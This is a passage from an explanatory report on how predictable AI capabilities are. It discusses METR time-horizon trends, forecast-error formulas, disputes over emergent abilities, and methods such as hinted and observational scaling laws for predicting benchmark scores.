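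Measured progress from 2023 to 2025 fell between the two trends, much nearer the slow one. On METR's newer tasks, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had one of 320 minutes, or a little over five hours. Over those 2.7 years, the slow trend would have led to about two hours and the fast one to more than 120 hours.

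Uncertainty grows more slowly in forecasts of when AI will reach a given level than in forecasts of what level it will reach by a given date. A time horizon of 16 hours must double about 3.4 times to reach one working month, which takes 10 months on the fast trend and 23 on the slow one. Reaching one working year takes 1.7 years on the fast trend and 4 on the slow one. The gap between the two dates grows in proportion to the number of doublings, while the gap between the two levels grows exponentially with time. It is therefore easier to forecast when AI will be able to do month-long tasks than how long a task it will be able to do in 2029.

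### How much the estimates depend on the tasks

Some of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the current growth rate precisely. When METR added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The new estimate also used fewer models, though most of them were also in the first.

The change lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The steeper trend barely affects a forecast for next month, but over three years, a doubling time of 109 days means growth of about 1,100-fold, compared with about 5,000-fold at 89 days.

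METR considers the new task set better, and its estimates for recent models became more precise. Claude Opus 4.5's upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the other 26. These long tasks matter most to a forecast about month-long work.

METR's published intervals leave out some sources of forecast error. Kwa and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling their task families, tasks and attempts, then recalculating the trend each time. The intervals therefore reflect how much the result depends on the particular tasks used, but not how much AI progress might speed up or slow down next year. When they extended the trend to month-long tasks, their 80% interval was only about two years wide. They stated that this interval excluded most of their uncertainty,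 which came from future changes in the trend and differences between the tests and real work.

### A formula for the growth of forecast error

How much should a forecaster widen the range as the forecast reaches further? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived an answer and tested it on the falling costs of many technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount (the drift) plus a random shock:

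y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift and n is the shock, which has a mean of zero and a variance of K². Shocks accumulate because each year's cost builds on the last. If an invention makes a product unusually cheap this year, the expected cost is lower in every later year too.

A forecaster doesn't know μ, and estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes. The forecast for t years ahead is today's value plus t times this estimate, so the error has two parts:

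error = t × (true drift − estimated drift) + (sum of the next t shocks)

The second part comes from new shocks. Each shock adds K² to the variance, so t of them add tK². This uncertainty would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

The first part comes from the limited record. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, each with its own shock, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in it by t, which multiplies the variance by t². Adding the two parts gives

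variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m)

The two terms are equal when t = m. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the trend contributes more than all future shocks combined. The typical error grows roughly with the square root of the distance over short distances, and roughly in proportion to the distance once t exceeds m.

The second term divided by the total is t/(t + m), which is the share of the variance that comes from uncertainty about the trend. For a three-year forecast, that share is 16% with 16 years of data and 38% with five. If the trend started at the beginning of 2024, there are fewer than three years of data, and the share is more than half.

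This crossover point happens to be close to the three-year limit that people attribute to AI forecasters, but it comes only from arithmetic and doesn't show that forecasters stop there for this reason. The formula has no sudden jump in uncertainty at three years or any other distance. The crossover point moves with the length of the record, so a technology with 16 years of steady data has a crossover at 16 years.

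In this model, more frequent AI releases don't improve the estimate of the drift. That estimate is the average yearly change, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel out. Twenty releases over two years therefore give no better an estimate than two releases, one at the start and one at the end. Extra releases do help in an ordinary straight-line fit, such as METR's, which treats departures from the trend as temporary. Real AI data probably lie between the two cases, because some departures are measurement noise, which averages out, and others are new training methods, which later developers keep.

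In Farmer and Lafond's data, for example, transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, with K at 0.24. With five years of past data, the formula gives a typical error (one standard deviation) of a factor of 1.7 in either direction for a three-year forecast and 3.7 for a ten-year forecast. Having 16 years of data helps the longer forecast more, reducing its typical error to a factor of 2.6, while the three-year error falls only to 1.6.

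The forecaster also has to estimate K, and with a very short record that estimate can be far too low. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for m = 5 past changes and has no meaningful value for three or fewer, so the method can't put a sensible range on a forecast made from only three yearly changes.

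### The test on historical technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from milk and beer to solar panels and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible year, they estimated the trend from the five preceding changes in cost and made forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

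The errors grew with forecast distance at almost the rate the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks tend to come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress often precedes another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their model matched the size of the errors at nearly every distance. Technologies sometimes broke from their trends, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. At the longest distances, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast.

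They also varied how many past years of data they used, and 16 years gave smaller errors than four, eight or 12. This is roughly what one would expect if each technology kept the same underlying trend throughout. The result is indirect evidence for using the longest available record, and so for METR's 207-day figure over the 89-day one. But if AI progress changed pace in 2024, older data would pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies.

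Applying these results to AI requires care for other reasons too. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies using the full records, so they excluded cases such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which trends would last. They also studied costs, which are easier to compare over time than abilities. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, with K rising almost in step with the rate of improvement. On a logarithmic scale, training compute grows nearly twice as fast as costs fell for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53. We therefore can't infer from their sample how large the shocks in AI should be.

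Knowing an input may not make up for a short record. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend a cost trend over time with forecasts that link cost to the total amount produced so far, a relationship known as Wright's law. The second method did only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases both methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Cumulative production isn't the same as training compute, but the result is a reason not to assume that a well-measured input removes most of the error in forecasts of an output.

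### Which curve to extend

The formula assumes a constant average rate of progress. If progress is speeding up, a forecaster also has to decide what kind of acceleration to expect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested how well the data can settle this.

The study used four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another Epoch AI built from the WeirdML benchmark. In WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools.

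Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The other curves included a line with a single bend, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The time horizon was already in logarithms, so a straight line fitted to it means exponential growth, and an exponential curve means even faster growth.

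A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the earlier part of the record, measured its errors on later models, then added one more data point and repeated this. Its main test used errors within six months of the last fitted point, a compromise between testing real forecasts and having enough data. It then checked whether removing single data points, or blocks of them, changed which curve performed best. Any curve that beat the usual best performer in at least 5% of these checks counted as one of the best.

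Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. The two separate lines fit those three best overall. They showed a sudden jump with reasoning models, which then improved two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several other accelerating curves also fit well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate.

Curves that score equally well in this test can still give different forecasts for 2029, because six months is too short for their differences to show. Suppose a capability index is now rising by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the ECI since reasoning models arrived. The three curves below start at the same level and rise at the same initial rate, with t in years. Their other numbers are invented for illustration.

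| Curve | Points gained after six months | Points gained after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 14t | 7.0 | 42 |
| Quadratic: 14t + 2t² | 7.5 | 60 |
| Hyperbola: 224/(4 − t) − 56 | 8.0 | 168 |

At six months, the straight line, the quadratic and the hyperbola differ by at most one point, which the scatter of individual releases could easily hide. At three years they differ by up to 126 points, and at four years the hyperbola has no finite value. The gap between the straight line and the quadratic grows with the square of the length of the forecast, so it is 36 times as large at three years as at six months.

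None of the eight curves was an S-curve, in which growth eventually levels off. METR says it doesn't fit one to its own data because the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Progress may level off within three years, but a forecaster can't tell from the curve so far where that will happen.

The acceleration may also not extend to all skills. WeirdML showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its data best. This could be because developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, or because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones during training. Progress on skills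 that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

Two lines with a break between them fit the ECI data best, but they could be fitted only after the break. A forecaster in August 2024 might have extended the ECI trend for non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, and expected a gain of 18 points in three years. The trend since then implies a gain of 42 points. To get close to that figure, the forecaster would have had to anticipate a kind of model that no company had yet released.

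## Why are specific capabilities hard to predict even when compute is known?

Even a forecaster who knew a future model's compute and training methods couldn't tell from its predicted loss which tasks it could do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports that loss falls predictably as models grow, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Language models also have so many possible uses that nobody has a full list of them.

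### Smooth loss and abrupt skills

Three-digit addition is a clear example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. OpenAI trained all of them on the same amount of text, so compute rose in proportion to size, and the jump from 8% to 80% took about 13 times as much compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it increases that much in about 19 months.

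DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, reached 60%. But DeepMind trained no version between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, so accuracy could have risen gradually between those sizes. In the third example, the success rate of Google models that write programs hardly changed as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when the number doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion.

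Loss can stay smooth even when specific capabilities are hard to predict, because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, is an example of a model having unlisted uses. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

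### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that appear abruptly as models get larger. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to chance until training compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above chance, so a forecaster who has seen only the scores below the threshold has no upward trend to extrapolate.

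Many of their cases involve few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model answers the next question without further training. The table gives some of the thresholds. LaMDA and PaLM are Google language models.

| Ability | Model | Training compute at the threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
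| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with a prompt to write out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- to five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds span more than four orders of magnitude and don't follow task difficulty. Eight-digit addition appears at less compute than three-digit addition because researchers had fine-tuned LaMDA (trained it further) to write down its intermediate steps, while GPT-3 had only the examples in its prompt. Thresholds also differ between model families. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and LaMDA at about 10²³, so a forecaster can't assume that one family's threshold applies to another.

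GPT-3's results on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, misled even its developers. The model did no better than chance when they gave it one example. They suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM without such a redesign, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and PaLM scored above chance.

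Wei and colleagues noted that scoring might explain part of the pattern. A test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for nearly correct ones, so it can hide steady improvement. In six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many contributors, they found that loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose accuracy hadn't improved. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where no answer is partly correct. They also couldn't tell from the falling loss when accuracy would jump.

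In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the suspicion about scoring into a formula. Suppose an answer takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

As loss falls smoothly, p rises smoothly too. For an answer with 20 steps, the formula gives the following.

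| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily down the table, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero until p reaches about 0.9 and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in GPT-3 models' arithmetic ability depended on how it was measured, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. When they still required fully correct answers but added more test questions, the smaller models scored above chance. A model that gets one problem in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems.

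They also found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases of emergence that other researchers had reported in BIG-Bench. One gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and the other only if the output matches the target exactly. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which gives credit for partial confidence, the jumps disappeared. Some reported cases might also be due to luck. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families of models, researchers had some 88,000 combinations to search for a jump (the paper's estimate is closer to a million).

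Researchers made a small network seem to acquire an ability suddenly by changing how they scored it. Its accuracy at reading handwritten digits rose smoothly with its size, but the improvement looked abrupt when they gave credit only for reading several digits without a mistake.

### What a smooth curve underneath doesn't settle

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their work showed only that some claimed cases were artefacts of scoring. They couldn't test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which weren't public. They also mention a hypothesis under which some jumps would be real. If training text contains many separate subtasks, and larger networks can learn more of them, then a network couldn't do a task that needs several until it had learned the last one. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists didn't think the work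 fully ruled out emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

For forecasting, it matters more that users often need the whole answer to be right. A 20-line program with two wrong lines usually doesn't work, and a proof with two wrong steps is invalid. When p, the probability of getting each line or step right, rises from 0.90 to 0.98, a tool's success rate on 20-line programs rises from about one in eight to two in three. People who use the tool, or lose work to it, will experience that as a jump even if p rose smoothly.

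The smooth curve helps a forecaster who can measure p, the share of steps a model gets right, and extrapolate it very precisely. But if the forecast for p is 0.95 and could be wrong by 0.02 in either direction, the chance of a perfect 20-step answer could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. Longer tasks magnify forecasting errors more. Over 200 steps, a model that gets 98% of steps right finishes without a mistake less than 2% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right does so 82% of the time. Real steps also aren't independent, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula implies, so the forecaster would have to predict that ability as well.

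### How a multiple-choice score loses its link to compute

Multiple-choice tests might seem to avoid this problem, since the model only has to pick an option. They are hard to predict too, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) worked out one reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

They tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on 12 well-known benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed its training compute. They repeated this at every stage of the calculation that turns a model's raw output into a mark:

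1. The calculation starts from the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives an ordinary probability. This leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, so their rank correlation with compute stays the same.
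3. The next stage discards everything except the options on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Only about 40% of the questions now had a correlation above 0.75.
4. Finally, the model gets a mark if the correct option has the highest probability. This weakened the correlation further.

Most of the predictability is lost at the third stage, where the wrong options first affect the score. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is marked right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it is marked wrong. Knowing the probability of the right answer therefore isn't enough to predict the score.

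The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can spoil a forecast. The probabilities in each row add up to far less than 100% because the model assigns most of its probability to text that isn't one of the options.

| Training compute | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options together | Right option's share after rescaling | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1 |
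| 10 | 4% | 6% | 2% | 33% | 0 |
| 100 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 50% | 1 |

Even when the probability a model assigns to the correct option doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, its score on the question can go from one to zero and back to one.

In the real data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute grew. But two cases with the same probability on the right option could have probabilities on the wrong ones that differed by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues say that averaging over a whole benchmark doesn't cancel these differences. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score on a question changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so there is no reason for gains and losses to balance.

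Switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in the 2023 paper, but this result shows that a curve without jumps can still be hard to forecast. The Brier score uses the rescaled probabilities from the third stage, and in 2024 it turned out to be hardly more predictable than those probabilities.

One possible remedy is to fit a separate trend to each wrong option of each question. Schaeffer and colleagues have some hope for this because the probabilities rise together, but they don't know whether such trends would hold at larger scales. The remedy wouldn't apply to tests where the model writes a program or a proof, because those don't have a short list of wrong answers.

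### OpenAI's advance predictions for GPT-4

At least one developer has predicted a specific skill before its model was finished. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. Its researchers made this prediction shortly after training started, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it was accurate.

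They then tried HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions and a computer checks whether they work. Here the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers worked with each problem's pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed, and averaged its logarithm over a group of problems. The result followed an approximate power law:

−(average log of the pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

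C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. As an invented example, suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5. The geometric average of the pass rates then rises from 1.8% to 14%, 37% and 61%. The logarithm shows progress even when pass rates are very low, where an ordinary average would look nearly flat.

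OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the report, was very accurate. The other five predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

Extrapolating over a thousandfold increase in compute is impressive, since the largest training runs take more than four years to grow that much at fivefold a year. But an outsider forecasting four years ahead would have had to guess the training method as well, whereas OpenAI had already designed GPT-4 and had trained the small models in a similar way. The approach also works only if every model solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. The problems that small models never solve would be the most informative about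 new abilities, but they have no pass rate to extrapolate.

The same report describes a task on which extrapolating the trend gave the wrong prediction. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the solved examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. The model then gets a case that breaks this pattern, such as someone who risks $500 for a small chance of winning $5 and happens to win. The right answer is that the bet was a mistake, but the examples could lead the model to judge by the result.

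Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extended the earlier curve would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse. Two years later, most of the models tested in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) had nearly perfect accuracy on the task.

### Methods for predicting single skills

Researchers have since tried to make forecasts from the flat part of the curve. Many first predict loss from compute and then predict a task score from loss, but the second step is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise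 calls scaling laws for task scores "substantially noisier and less reliable".

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) claims that a skill becomes predictable once loss falls below a certain threshold. This doesn't give forecasters a fixed range in orders of magnitude, because they have to wait until a model crosses the threshold.

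Even a known loss threshold would be hard to turn into a date. Under the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, lowering the loss by 0.02 from Chinchilla's level takes about 2.3 times the compute, so misplacing the threshold by 0.02 shifts the forecast by roughly six months at today's growth. At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, close to the largest known training runs, the loss is nearer its floor and the same reduction takes nearly 40 times the compute. The same error would then shift the forecast by more than two years, if the formula still holds so far beyond the data it was fitted to.

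Fine-tuning gives an earlier signal of when an ability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that could only guess at a task and trained them further on examples of it. The ability then appeared in less capable models than it would have without fine-tuning. They varied the number of examples to measure this shift, and fitted a curve that predicts when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded. In some cases they could tell whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability, which is about ten months ahead if compute grows fivefold a year.

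Finer metrics allow forecasts across larger increases in compute. OpenAI's forecast using pass rates covered three orders of magnitude of compute, but measuring a very low pass rate takes many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Researchers can avoid this sampling by measuring the probability of the correct answer directly, but that probability is only loosely related to the final score.

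Some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict how a model's accuracy will change with further scaling. The network uses the accuracy observed so far and the model's loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its mean absolute error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped scaling laws. It also worked on model families that weren't in its training data. Since it relies partly on past accuracy, it probably helps least with skills that haven't yet begun to appear.

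In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford (2026) gave small models part of the answer so that they no longer scored close to zero. In much of the work, they tested Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Without help, Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved at most about 2% of the problems. When the prompt included a worked solution with half its words hidden, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

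Accuracy rose smoothly with more help, in much the same way as it rose with more compute. The researchers could therefore fit a single formula to both:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

H is the amount of help, C is training compute and σ is the logistic function, as in METR's time horizon. The curve runs from a lower level l to an upper level u, but accuracy never drops below F, the level for guessing. The researchers fitted the formula to small models with various amounts of help, then set H to zero and entered a large model's compute to forecast how well it would do unaided.

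In the version that worked best on Delphi, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped by influencing the choice of each token. The formula, fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's accuracy of 25.9% to within three percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, using hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the standard law predicted almost 100% for a Qwen2.5 model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by three points.

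This matches the three orders of magnitude that OpenAI's forecast covered, but it is weaker evidence in one way, because the largest Delphi model already existed and its score was available to check against, whereas OpenAI committed to its forecast in advance. The method also needed several training runs at each level of compute. When most levels had only the original run, the average error over nine fits rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The target was also modest by current standards. The largest known training run used about 5,000 times as much compute as the largest Delphi model, and GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, after training on some of the benchmark's practice problems.

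Hints also require a correct worked solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to build benchmarks with such solutions that leading models haven't already saturated. An open theorem has no known solution to reveal, so nobody could use the method to predict when an AI system will prove it.

### Skills that nobody has thought to test

All these methods start from a set of questions someone has already written. Developers don't explicitly train language models on most of the tasks people later give them through prompts, and Wei and colleagues think we probably don't know the full range of tasks existing models can do.

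Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this by asking language models to predict whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. The researchers think nobody should give this task to a language model. The data covered more than 7,000 defendants and included predictions by COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. The prompts came from an earlier experiment in which people without legal training made the same predictions.

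The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to COMPAS's 66%. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms (predicting a new crime that didn't happen) was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model had learned both a questionable skill and a bias in using it, presumably from ordinary training text.

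Accuracy on this task improved as the models grew, so a forecaster with results from the smaller models might have predicted the larger models' accuracy fairly well. But someone first had to think of testing language models on questions about criminal defendants. This illustrates Sempere's objection that forecasters can't give a probability to a possibility they haven't considered. Ganguli and colleagues add that many of the most surprising abilities appear only in large models, so experiments on small ones are a poor way to look for them.

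## Which measures of ability rise smoothly with compute?

Average scores over many tasks follow training compute much more closely than scores on single tasks do. David Owen measured the difference in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using eleven language model architectures whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. When he extrapolated to models with ten times as much compute, his predictions for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, were off by 6 percentage points on average. His predictions for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by 18 points on average, which was still clearly better than chance.

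If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs take about 17 months to grow tenfold. Owen's errors therefore apply to forecasts made less than a year and a half ahead by someone who knows how much compute the future model will use.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose models fail each of 100 tasks completely until training compute passes that task's threshold, and always succeed after that. Suppose also that the thresholds are spread at random across four orders of magnitude, roughly the range that Wei and colleagues found for abrupt abilities. A tenfold increase in compute then takes models past about 25 thresholds, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the average score rises by about 25 percentage points. A forecaster can predict this rise without knowing which tasks will change, but can only give each task a 25% chance of being among them.

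This works because the thresholds are independent of each other. Suppose instead that the forecast for each of n tasks has a typical error s, and that the errors on any two tasks have a correlation r. Then

typical error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging over 100 tasks cuts the error to a tenth if r = 0 and doesn't reduce it if r = 1. For any value in between, the error never falls below s√r, however many tasks are averaged.

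Owen's results suggest that errors on different tasks are slightly correlated. If the errors on 23 tasks were independent and 18 points each, the error of the average would be 3.8 points, but he found 6. A correlation of 0.07 would explain the gap, though this is a rough estimate because the 18-point figure also covers BIG-Bench tasks outside the Hard set. With that correlation, the error of the average would still be almost 5 points with a thousand tasks.

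Correlated errors arise when something affects many tasks at once. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, they raised the ECI, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's mathematics index together. Epoch AI notes that developers also let models use more compute while answering and trained them more with reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs) in the same few months. Averaging forecasts of all three indices would have missed this acceleration, as would following only one.

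Errors can also be in the same direction within one benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in multiple-choice tests, the effect of the wrong options doesn't cancel out over many questions.

### A few abilities behind many scores

Correlation between tasks also helps forecasters. If scores tend to rise together, a few numbers can describe most of the differences between models.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for such numbers in the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in a similar way. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores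 that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. One sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation. A second sum, which emphasised mathematics and programming, and a third, which mostly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97%.

Within each family, the general ability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. But families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore described scores in two steps:

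ability = a + b × log C

score = σ(weighted sum of abilities + constant)

C is training compute, a and b differ between families, and σ is the logistic function. All families share the second formula, so researchers can fit it to many models at once, including models whose developers haven't disclosed their training compute.

Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. The cutoff between the two groups was 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute, because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The predictions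 were accurate, and scores that had looked like sudden jumps followed smooth S-shaped curves once there were enough models to fill in the gaps.

They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two sets of tasks for AI agents, using only results from models that scored at least 10% lower. Programming ability mattered a lot for both.

A model's training compute was a much worse predictor than its benchmark scores, probably because model families differ in how much ability they gain from the same compute. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, were far more capable than expected from their training compute. Ruan and colleagues think this is because Phi's training data included text generated by other models, and Phi's total doesn't include the compute used to generate that text.

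This limits the method's use in long-range forecasting. It predicts a model's score on a hard task from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, so someone must first either train and test the model or forecast its benchmark scores. Forecasting those scores from compute requires values of a and b for a model family that doesn't exist yet.

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them on 20 models that came out by 1 September, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models at the time. The predictions for the four tasks held up. This is better evidence than a test on existing models, but it covers only four months and ends less than two weeks before the first reasoning models came out.

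### How Epoch AI fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on a similar idea, but it describes each model with a single ability. Ho and colleagues borrowed the approach from item response theory, which testing bodies use to compare students who sat different exams. They assumed that

score = σ(α(A − D))

A is the model's ability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

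None of these numbers is known in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They started with the same ability for every model and the same difficulty for every benchmark, then adjusted all the values together until the formula matched the actual scores as closely as possible.

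Two tests can be compared when some models have taken both. If models that score 90% on one test score only 20% on another, the second must be harder. A chain of such comparisons can connect tests that no single model could usefully take together. WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, is too easy to separate current models, and GPT-2, a model from 2019, would score zero on FrontierMath, but models released in the years between connect the two tests.

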